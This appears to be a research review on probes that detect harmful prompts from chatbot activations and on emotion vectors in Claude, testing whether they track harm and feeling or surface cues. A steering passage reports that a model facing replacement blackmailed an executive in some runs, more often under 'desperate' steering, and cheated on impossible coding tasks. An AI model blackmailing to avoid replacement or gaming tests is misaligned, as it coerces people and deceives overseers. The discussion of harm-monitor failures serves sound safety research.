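The probes reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93. Among the text-only classifiers, counting sequences of three to five characters reached 0.73, counting single words reached 0.68, and prompt length alone reached 0.51. The probes beat the best of these by 0.15 to 0.20 on average, so they used information that the counts missed, possibly how "kill" combines with its object. That is closer to harm than a list of alarming words, but a probe could also classify many of these prompts correctly by detecting that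 a violent verb has a person as its target.

A stronger text-only classifier might have narrowed the lead. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used 2,248 prompts reworded so that harmful requests looked harmless and harmless ones looked harmful. Across 15 chatbots, the median AUC of a linear probe was 0.81, against 0.75 for word counts. But classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning from a small separate network, reached 0.79 to 0.81. (These probes read the end of the request. Probes that read the activations just before the answer caught more harmful requests, but mostly by following the chatbot's own decision to refuse.)

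A probe that only matches a classifier using sentence embeddings may still detect more than surface cues, because embeddings also carry information about how words combine. Everything a probe can detect comes from the text, so a good enough text-only classifier could match any probe, even one that detects harm perfectly. Losing to a stronger text classifier therefore rules out very little. If a probe beats a classifier that uses only word counts, though, word counts can't be the whole explanation for its accuracy.

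Tsatsos mainly tested whether a probe still works after the model is trained further. He applied each probe unchanged to a chatbot made from the same base model and to a version trained on another model's written reasoning. Training on written reasoning had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°. By simple geometry, a probe should keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups after a 30° rotation. The probes kept 88% to 98% in the models trained on written reasoning, and their AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 across all the models. Whatever these probes detect was therefore largely present before developers trained the models to refuse requests, although some human feedback may have reached the base models through their training text.

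### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

XSTest varies the meaning of alarming words, but its safe prompts are often about different topics from its unsafe ones, such as stopping a program rather than murder. Requests about the same dangerous topic are harder to tell apart. For example, a security team may need to analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation, while a criminal wants to adapt the same program for an attack.

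*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested five probes trained on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. It used pairs of requests that shared a topic and had a similar form, but only one request in each pair asked for harmful help. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand. The probes had an AUC of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test, but 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs.

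Schwarz set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests in the ordinary data. At these thresholds, the probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts but 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the pairs. Other kinds of classifier trained on the same activations flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

The good result on XSTest is weaker evidence than it looks, because Schwarz compared XSTest's safe prompts with harmful prompts from a different collection, AdvBench. XSTest's own unsafe prompts share cues with the safe ones, which stops a classifier from succeeding by recognising words or style. On Schwarz's comparison, text-only classifiers did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99.

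The probes still used more than word counts. Text-only classifiers trained on the same ordinary data fell to an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57 on the pairs, close to chance, while the probes ranked the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. A single threshold worked poorly across pairs because a harmless request about malware could score higher than a harmful request about something milder.

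### Prompts from new sources

A probe can also learn the phrasing habits of one collection of prompts, which researchers can check by testing it on another collection. In one test, Wang and colleagues trained a probe on the largest Llama model to separate ordinary prompts from a collection called ForbiddenQuestions. It was 99.4% accurate on held-out prompts from these sources, but flagged only 0.4% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench. One likely explanation is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench and the ordinary prompts are mostly instructions, so a probe that had learned to classify questions as malicious would produce these results.

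Some of the fall in accuracy may come from the threshold. A probe can rank malicious prompts above ordinary ones in a new collection but give both low scores, so that it flags almost nothing. Wang and colleagues report accuracy rather than AUC, so we can't tell whether the ranking was bad or the threshold was badly placed. Their 2025 paper tests word counts only on familiar data, although Tsatsos summarises their work as showing that word counts also failed on new data. That failure does appear in Schwarz's results and in Tsatsos's own.

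Tsatsos tested the XSTest probes on prompts from OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues' benchmark for excessive refusal. The test used 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation classified as safe, and 655 that it classified as toxic. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text-only classifier. Their lead over the classifier, previously 0.15–0.20, was now 0.03–0.20.

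Tsatsos also added 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. The table gives the percentage of each kind of prompt that the probes flagged at their default threshold:

| Base model | Ordinary | Sounds harmful, judged safe | Judged toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3% | 29% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 35% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3% | 42% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 29% | 81% |

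All four probes distinguished toxic prompts from ordinary ones well, with an AUC of at least 0.94. But they also flagged about a third of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful (middle column), a problem that testing only ordinary and toxic prompts would have missed. Moving the threshold to reduce these false alarms would make the probes miss more toxic prompts. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

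### Hard negatives in ten languages

Translation changes almost every word of a prompt, so a probe that still works afterwards can't depend on particular English words. Earlier work had found that harm probes trained in English also work well in other languages. Balani and Panda asked whether this finding depended on using harmless prompts that were too easy to tell from harmful ones in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026).

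They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on translations into nine other languages. The easy version paired 200 harmful prompts from AdvBench with 250 ordinary instructions, and the hard version used XSTest. Prompt length alone separated harmful from harmless with an AUC of 0.69 in the easy version and only 0.53 in the hard one. For the chatbot Qwen2.5-7B, the probes' AUC in some of the languages was:

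| Language | Easy prompts | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The average fall was 0.017 in languages with a lot of training text, 0.042 in a middle group, and 0.276 in the three languages with the least. A second chatbot, Aya Expanse, gave similar results.

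Poor translation doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. The Telugu and Vietnamese prompts matched about equally well, but the fall was 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Another possible cause is that some languages need many more tokens per word. When Balani and Panda allowed for tokens per word and translation quality, the link between the fall and the amount of training text was no longer statistically significant. With only nine languages, they couldn't separate these causes.

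The high scores also call for caution. The French prompts were translations of the probe's English training prompts, so the probe could do well by recognising the same request in another language. Balani and Panda also don't mention holding out whole types of prompt in their English test. This may be why their 0.997 is so much higher than Tsatsos's 0.88 to 0.93, although the models and the methods of reading activations also differed. Success in French shows that the activations carry something more stable than English words, but not that the probe can classify an unfamiliar kind of request.

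### A failing probe and what the model represents

Balani and Panda's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the representation of harmfulness itself degrades in languages with little training text. The model might represent harm in Amharic along a different direction, which a probe trained in English would miss. Training a second probe on Amharic prompts could test this. If it detected types of harmful request that weren't in its training data, that would show that the model does represent harmfulness in Amharic and the English probe missed it.

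Schwarz ran this kind of check on three of the models by training new probes on the matched pairs. The new probes reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets of pairs. The activations therefore contained information that distinguished the requests, but the original probes used little of it.

Wang and colleagues draw a similar contrast using the models' own answers. They told three chatbots to answer "Yes" if a prompt was harmful and "No" if it was safe, and the chatbots were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each collection. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use this understanding.

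However, the chatbots answered questions only about the original prompts. Word counts also did very well on prompts like these, so words alone could explain the chatbots' high scores. A fair comparison would require asking the chatbots about the cleaned prompts and XSTest's safe prompts, which misled the probes. If a chatbot called a question about making bread harmful, it would be making the same mistake as the probes.

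A smaller experiment by Schwarz comes closer to a fair comparison. When asked which request in a matched pair was harmful, Qwen 2.5 32B chose correctly in both orders for 144 of 151 pairs (95%). The probe's AUC on the same requests was 0.82, but choosing between two requests on the same topic is easier than judging every request by one threshold. Within the main 70 pairs, the probe for this model ranked the harmful request higher 93% of the time, so most of the gap may come from the difference between the tasks.

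Even if a new probe succeeds in Amharic, the model may not use the information the probe reads. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) made probes for malicious input transfer better to new data, but it claims only "a more transferable *readout*, not a verified concept".

### Mistakes about harm and successes at detecting its sound

Whether a probe is mistaken to respond to the question about the Python process depends on what the probe's feature represents. If the feature represents sounding harmful, the response is correct and only the label "harm" is wrong.

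The four probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. An accurate detector of harm would have flagged none of these prompts, and an accurate detector of harmful-sounding prompts would have flagged all of them, so neither description fits the probes very well.

We can compare the effects of sounding harmful and being harmful by how much the flagged share rises across the table. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rises by 34 percentage points from ordinary prompts to safe prompts that sound harmful, and by another 24 points from those to toxic prompts. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rises are 29 and 52 points. Sounding harmful seems to matter more than being harmful for the Llama probe, and less for the probe on the larger Qwen model. The second rise may overstate the effect of being harmful, though, because the toxic prompts may also sound worse than the safe ones.

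Neither XSTest nor OR-Bench was designed to include harmful requests that sound harmless, like the calm message about a barbecue in a tent. Without such requests, a probe that responds only when a request is harmful and uses alarming words would look like a good detector of harm. Mishra and colleagues' reworded prompts include many harmful requests that sound harmless. When the researchers set the probes' thresholds to give as many false alarms as the chatbots' own refusals did, a linear probe caught only about 31% of the harmful prompts.

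A probe may also make errors that no single feature in the network makes. If a network has separate features for harm and for alarming wording, a probe trained on prompts where the two occur together might give weight to both.

### Who decides what is harmful

XSTest's labels reflect its authors' view of what a well-calibrated chatbot should refuse. OR-Bench relies on automated moderation, and Schwarz labeled the matched pairs himself. An automated judge agreed with 94% of Schwarz's labels, which is reassuring but isn't an independent measurement of harm.

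Mistaken labels are unlikely to explain most of the false alarms on OR-Bench. The probe for Qwen2.5-32B flagged about 383 of the 1,319 prompts labeled safe. If 5% of these prompts, or 66, were really harmful, and the probe flagged them at the same rate as the toxic prompts, 81%, then about 53 of its 383 flags would be correct. The other 330 would still be false alarms.

The labels may themselves depend on wording, which is harder to correct. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a test in which raters score two versions of the same request that differ only in wording. If a rater's two harm scores differ by more than 30 points, the method counts the rater as responding to the wording.

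The text of a request may also not be enough to determine whether it is harmful. Schwarz treats harmfulness as depending on the text, the user's intention and the context, including whether the user has permission. A security team and a criminal could ask the same question about a malicious program, and a probe would give both the same score. At most, the probe could represent how harmful the request is likely to be, given what the user has written.

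### What a finite set of tests leaves open

Two prompts that differ in harm always differ in some other way too. "Kill a Python process" and "kill a person" differ in whether the target is human, so a probe that separates them may be detecting people. Researchers can add a harmless question about killing a character in a video game, but then the harmful and harmless prompts also differ in whether they are about real life or a game. Some property other than harm will fit all the results, however many pairs researchers add.

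Sober and colleagues recommend preferring simpler hypotheses, which rules out contrived properties such as "harmful, unless the request is about beekeeping". A simple cue that nobody thought to control for is a more serious worry.

Schwarz reviewed every matched pair for similarity, but a word-count classifier trained on some of the pairs still separated the requests in others with an AUC of 0.955. Adding the activations to such a classifier did not clearly improve its performance. The pairs removed the cues that the original probes relied on but left others that a new classifier could learn. So the success of Schwarz's retrained probes doesn't show that they detected harm either.

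Researchers sometimes can't rule out a cue even when they know about it. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) studies probes that detect malicious instructions on the screen of a computer operated by an AI agent. One probe separated screens with these instructions from clean screens almost perfectly, but barely separated screens with harmless banners from clean ones (AUC 0.54). This suggests that it wasn't just detecting extra text. But the banners matched the malicious instructions only in position and shape, so the probe might have been detecting the density of the text or the fact that it read like instructions.

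Training on one kind of hard negative can also shift a probe's errors to other harmless requests. Mishra and colleagues' probes learned not to flag harmless requests with alarming words after training on many similar examples. With the threshold set on those requests, a linear probe flagged 59% of another group of harmless requests, those with misleading framing. The chatbots refused only about 4% of that group.

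One could reply that a cue which still separates harmful from harmless requests across enough varied tests is no longer a surface cue. Suppose a feature activates strongly for harmful requests in ten languages, in alarming and calm wording, in questions and commands, and on hundreds of topics, but weakly for harmless requests that match them in all these respects. No word, topic or style could explain this, so the feature would have to combine information about what someone wants to do, to whom and with what result. A sceptic who still called it a surface cue would need to explain what more recognising harm in a text requires.

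The reply holds for cues in the wording only if the tests vary in different ways. Suppose a probe that reads a surface cue has a 50% chance of passing any one test. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing five of them is 1/2⁵, or about 3%. If all five share the same uncontrolled cue, the chance may still be close to 50%. Prompts written by different authors with different recipes are therefore stronger evidence than a larger number from one author. None of the probes discussed here has come close to passing such a series. Tsatsos's probes, for instance, did much worse on most of the models after a single change of benchmark.

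If raters or moderation models supply all the labels, even varied tests can't show whether a feature represents harm or only what raters would call harmful. The second property isn't a surface cue in the wording. It can hold across every language, topic and style, and it will match the labels in every test. To separate the two, researchers need cases like hourly doses of Tylenol, where toxicologists can establish a danger that raters miss.

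## Tests on emotion and danger features in language models

Researchers usually build harm probes from requests that people or moderation models have labelled, but Sofroniew and colleagues started from stories about people's feelings. Several results from their study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which includes the Tylenol message, bear on whether the features they found represent fear, danger or something else.

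### Building 171 emotion vectors

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, including "afraid", "angry", "brooding" and "smug". For each word, Claude wrote stories about a character feeling that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's fence, for a total of about 205,000 stories. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about fear had to convey it through details such as trembling hands or a tight chest.

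To get each emotion vector, the researchers averaged the activations for one emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The stories for every emotion covered the same 100 topics, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of topic.

The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions along which those activations varied most, enough to cover half of the variance. They then removed those directions from each vector. If v is an emotion vector and p is a neutral direction of length 1, the corrected vector is

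v − (v · p)p

For example, if v is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the corrected vector is (0, 4). The main findings also held without this step. Sofroniew and colleagues think some confounds probably remain. The correction can only remove what varies in neutral dialogues, so it would miss cues such as trembling hands and racing hearts, which seldom appear there.

The study's appendix gives five example stories for "afraid". In four of them nobody is in physical danger, although some characters could lose a reputation or a relationship. In one, a researcher dreads a video call with a rival. In another, a man drops his cup when he learns that his partner has been studying Russian, the language the man has used to complain about him. The vector therefore comes from a contrast between frightened characters and characters with other feelings, rather than between danger and safety.

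### What the dose test excludes

Even so, when Sofroniew and colleagues measured activation just before Claude's reply to the Tylenol message, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose increased to life-threatening levels.

Since only the number changes, it is the only surface cue left, and it could work through a rule such as "a large figure next to 'mg'". The researchers also compared 1,000 mg with 8,000 mg in another message, token by token. At the digit "1" or "8", the early layers showed no clear systematic difference. The vector for "terrified" separated the two doses only in later layers, which combine the number with its context. The digit alone therefore doesn't activate the vector, but the later layers might only reflect a rule that large amounts of medicine are alarming.

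To exclude that rule, researchers need a template in which a larger number means less danger. Suppose a diver writes "I have air for X more minutes and I'm ten minutes from the surface". A feature that represents danger should be high when X is 5 and low when X is 50, whereas one that responds to large numbers should do the opposite. If the diver is sixty minutes from the surface, 50 becomes dangerous too. A feature that tracked danger in all these cases would have to compare the two numbers, which would be hard to call a surface cue.

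### Whose emotion the vectors track

The researchers took their main dose measurement at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the network's reply. They compared this position with the end of the user's message on eight other prompts. The vectors' values at the colon correlated at 0.87 with their average values over the start of the reply, while the values at the end of the user's message correlated at 0.59. A high "afraid" value at the colon may therefore reflect the alarmed tone of the coming reply as well as the user's situation.

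In one test, a user's message gives a Tylenol dose of either 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg. The user feels "really great", reports that all the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was higher for 8,000 mg within the user's message, before the reply began. The user expresses no fear, so the vector can't simply be tracking the speaker's feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that it reflects the model's assessment of the situation.

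The emotion vectors aren't tied to one person. The researchers wrote 16 texts in which two people have different emotions. When a text later referred back to the first person, activation rose again for the vector matching that person's emotion and stayed low for the vector matching the second person's.

The researchers also derived vectors from dialogues in which the human and the AI had different emotions. The network had one set of directions for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another, nearly perpendicular set for the emotion of the other party. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" barely changed either set. The researchers found no direction reserved for Claude's own emotions, though they can't rule one out.

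They also did not find a direction for a lasting mood. They trained a classifier to recognise a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. It chose the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of test cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for random guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The original vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words.

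High activation of "afraid" therefore doesn't settle who is afraid, or whether anyone is. Other activations have to supply that. (The researchers also stress that none of this shows whether Claude feels anything.)

### Danger without fear and fear without danger

Sofroniew and colleagues interpret each vector as representing the concept of an emotion. On that reading, activating on the story of Teddy and his monster is correct for the "afraid" vector but would be an error for a danger feature.

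The list of 171 words includes "safe", which shows how easily feelings can be confused with facts. The stories for that word describe characters who feel safe, but campers can feel safe in a tent that is filling with carbon monoxide. A monitoring system that used this vector to check whether users were safe might wrongly classify them as safe when they had failed to notice a danger.

The message from the cheerful user with 8,000 mg rules out only the simplest fear-based content, that the speaker is afraid. Most people who read the message would be alarmed, so the vector could represent either that reaction or the danger. Four kinds of case would separate the candidates:

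| Case | Someone in the text is afraid | Most readers would be afraid | Danger as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campers fall asleep beside a lit barbecue in a closed tent | low | high | high |
| Teddy hides from the monster under his bed | high | low | low |
| A user contentedly takes 500 mg of Tylenol every hour | low | low | high |
| A zookeeper lets a huge, harmless spider walk over her face | low | high | low |

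Sofroniew and colleagues ran prompts similar to those in the first two rows. One user dismisses several weeks of sharp chest pains, and another plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours awake. Both are in danger, but neither sounds afraid. A third user is nervous about AI systems but faces no immediate threat. The researchers used these prompts to separate the user's emotion from that of the reply, and they work well for that. They can't separate danger from a reader's fear, because a sensible reader would worry about the chest pains and the drive. The last two rows test that distinction, but they also require the network to add up the doses and identify the spider as harmless.

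Another approach is to look for a danger direction with the same story method. Researchers would need four sets of stories, with average activations A (danger, frightened characters), B (danger, calm characters), C (safety, frightened characters) and D (safety, calm characters). Then

danger direction = ½[(A + B) − (C + D)]

fear direction = ½[(A + C) − (B + D)]

If the two directions were almost identical, this method would give no reason to think the network separates danger from fear. If they differed, researchers could see which one tracks the dose in the Tylenol message.

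The "afraid" vector need not represent danger, even if the network needs information about which doses are dangerous to identify which are frightening. That information could be in a separate feature that feeds the vector, much as a pharmacist's knowledge of toxic doses can cause her to worry without being the worry. Or the network may not need that information, having learned directly from its training text that people panic at such doses.

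### Preferences for 64 activities

Vectors for pleasant and unpleasant emotions raise a similar question about value in general. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, ranging from appealing to repugnant, and asked Claude to choose between each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. They converted the choices into Elo scores, as used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" 1,374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" 583.

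Next they asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the activation of the emotion vectors on the words describing the activity. Across activities, the "blissful" vector's activation correlated with the Elo score at 0.71, and the "hostile" vector's at −0.74. Either vector accounts for about half of the variation in the scores.

These correlations don't show that the vectors influence Claude's choices. Descriptions of fraud may activate "hostile" because of their wording, while Claude rejects fraud because its developers trained it to. That training can't fully explain Claude's preferences, though, because the base model already had similar ones, except that it was less averse to the unsafe and misaligned activities.

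The researchers then steered. They added a vector to the activations on the words of half the activities, left the other half alone, and repeated the choices. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that is d points ahead of another wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so if two activities start out level, adding "blissful" to one makes Claude choose it about 77% of the time, and adding "hostile" makes Claude choose it about 15% of the time. The researchers tried 35 vectors in this way. The better a vector had predicted the scores, the more steering with it changed them (r = 0.85).

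### What steering adds

Steering shows that these directions can influence Claude's choices. But the steering was strong, at half the average size of the activations, so it may exaggerate the directions' normal influence.

It also doesn't show what the features represent. Steering with "blissful" would make Claude choose the activity more often whether the network treated it as pleasant, as good, or as something a happy character would choose.

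Other steering experiments in the study narrow the options a little by showing that the "desperate" vector does more than make Claude use emotional words. In one, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at a tenth of the strength used for the activities, raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, "desperate" also increased cheating, sometimes with no visible emotion in the text.

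Steering with either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail. If the vectors represented only how good or bad things are, we would expect these two to have opposite effects. Under steering, Claude seems to behave more like a person with the particular emotion. On a function-based theory, this favours the view that the vectors represent a character's emotional state, because tracking that state would have helped the network predict how characters behave.

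The most direct effect of the "afraid" vector supports the same conclusion. The five tokens it promotes most include "panic" and "terror", and none of them is a word for danger. This evidence is weak because it doesn't account for what later layers do with the vector.

A better test would borrow from the experiments that separated harmfulness from refusal. Researchers could give Claude the story about the zookeeper, steer with the "afraid" vector, and ask whether the zookeeper is in danger and whether most people would be frightened in her place. If steering made Claude call the spider dangerous, the vector would have some influence on its judgements of danger. Researchers could also subtract the vector in the case of the calm user who takes Tylenol every hour, and see whether Claude still warns that the dose is dangerous.

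### Maps of emotion in other models

In Anthropic's study, researchers found the direction along which the 171 emotion vectors differ most. An emotion's position along it correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotion is (its valence). Position along a second direction correlated at 0.66 with arousal (how intense or activated the emotion is).

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, looked for the same structure in two small open models, using nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200. At the best layer, the correlation with valence was 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, so this finding isn't peculiar to Claude. Arousal was less robust. Its correlation reached 0.45 when Gemma had written the stories but only 0.21 when Apertus had. The two models also differed in where valence appeared: Apertus showed it only in the second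 half of its layers, while in Gemma it was strong early on and then faded. The researchers leave steering to future work, so they replicated the map of emotions but not its effect on behaviour.

The map also provides less evidence about value than any other part of Anthropic's study. Sofroniew and colleagues say they would expect a similar map from a simple numerical summary of the emotion words. A network can place "joyful" near "blissful" and far from "afraid" because of how people use those words, even if it cannot recognise good or bad events.

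In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) mapped emotions using Reddit comments labelled by human raters, to avoid the possibility that the map comes from the way language models write stories. The arrangement of emotions matched people's valence and arousal ratings better than chance in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. But they asked the models to name each comment's emotion and built the maps only from the comments the models got right, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, so the activations may partly reflect the answer the model was about to give.

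### Reversing valence on a fixed topic

A model could also respond to emotional topics without distinguishing good news from bad. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) tests this with sets of three messages on one topic, such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", the same sentence with "rejected from", and a neutral message about receiving an email. The score measured how strongly the model favored starting its reply with words such as "congratulations" over words such as "okay" and "sorry".

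A set counts as a flip if the good news raises the score above the neutral message's and the bad news lowers it below that. Three small models flipped on 69%, 80% and 85% of 100 sets. Venkatesh takes 50% as chance, which understates the result. A model that moved the score at random would flip on 25% of sets, and a model that responded only to the topic would never flip, because it would move the score the same way for good and bad news.

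Topic alone therefore can't explain the replies, but the words "accepted" and "rejected" can. Venkatesh also copied activations from the good or bad message into the neutral one, one layer at a time, to find which layers had the most effect. For bad news, these were typically 14% to 27% of the way through the network, and for good news, 53% to 66%. Venkatesh suggests this may be because early layers can detect distinctive words such as "rejected" and "failed" without much context. If so, the response to bad news may depend heavily on particular words.

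Researchers could remove this cue by using words whose valence depends on the topic:

| | "came back positive" | "came back negative" |
|---|---|---|
| My cancer biopsy | bad news | good news |
| The pregnancy test, after five years of trying | good news | bad news |

Here, as with Ana and the two bottles, neither the topic nor the result is enough by itself to show whether the news is good. One of Venkatesh's messages already includes a biopsy that "came back positive", but it also mentions that the patient needs further treatment, which by itself reveals that the news is bad. A model that got all four right would be combining the facts. It might still be responding to how the speaker feels rather than how good the news is, so researchers would also need a message from a speaker who is delighted by bad news they have misunderstood.

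### A valence direction in text, images, sound and brain recordings

If a network that processes pictures has a direction for valence, particular words can't explain that direction. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) looked for valence directions in several kinds of network. For text, Radwan used about 50 short paragraphs for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, without labelling any paragraph positive or negative. Radwan averaged the activations within each category and found the direction along which the nine averages differ most. In Llama-3-8B, this direction separated positive from negative sentences with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.83 for a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences.

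The same procedure worked for pictures and sounds. The direction for pictures correlated at 0.64 with people's valence ratings of 11,811 images, and the one for sounds had an AUC of 0.91. The procedure failed on recordings of people's brain activity while they watched emotional videos. Joy and fear fell on the same side of the direction, so it seemed to follow arousal rather than valence. Radwan then fitted a direction to valence labels instead, and this direction reached an AUC of 0.72 on people whose recordings were not used in the fitting.

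These are separate directions in separate networks, not one direction that all the networks share. Radwan argues that they are nonetheless interchangeable, because a classifier trained on text alone could sort images with an AUC of 0.96. But the classifier receives only one number s, the input's position along its own network's direction, and computes

probability of positive = σ(as + b)

where σ is the logistic function. As long as a is positive, a higher s always gives a higher probability, so the classifier can't change the order of the images, and AUC depends only on their order. That is why the figure for images was the same whether Radwan trained the classifier on text, sounds or brain recordings. It measures how well the image direction ranks images, and nothing has carried over from text except which end counts as positive.

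The networks didn't discover valence independently, because both learned partly from language. The image network was trained with a text network to match pictures with captions, and the sound network learned partly from descriptions in words. Pictures also have surface cues, such as smiling faces and rotting fruit. The image tests used people's ratings as the standard, and the brain recordings are themselves human reactions. The results therefore fit a direction that represents how people respond at least as well as one that represents how good or bad things are.

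Radwan also tested the text direction by removing it from the activations at every layer. This lowered accuracy at classifying sentences by between 5.5 and 37.2 percentage points in three language models, while removing random directions lowered it by less than one point. But a separate classifier, which Radwan had trained on the unaltered activations, gave the answers, so the fall shows only that this classifier relied on the direction. Steering tests the model's own use of the direction more directly. Adding the direction changed the sentiment of the generated text in Llama and Mistral models but had no detectable effect in Qwen or Gemma models, although the largest fall in accuracy, 37.2 points, was in a Qwen model.
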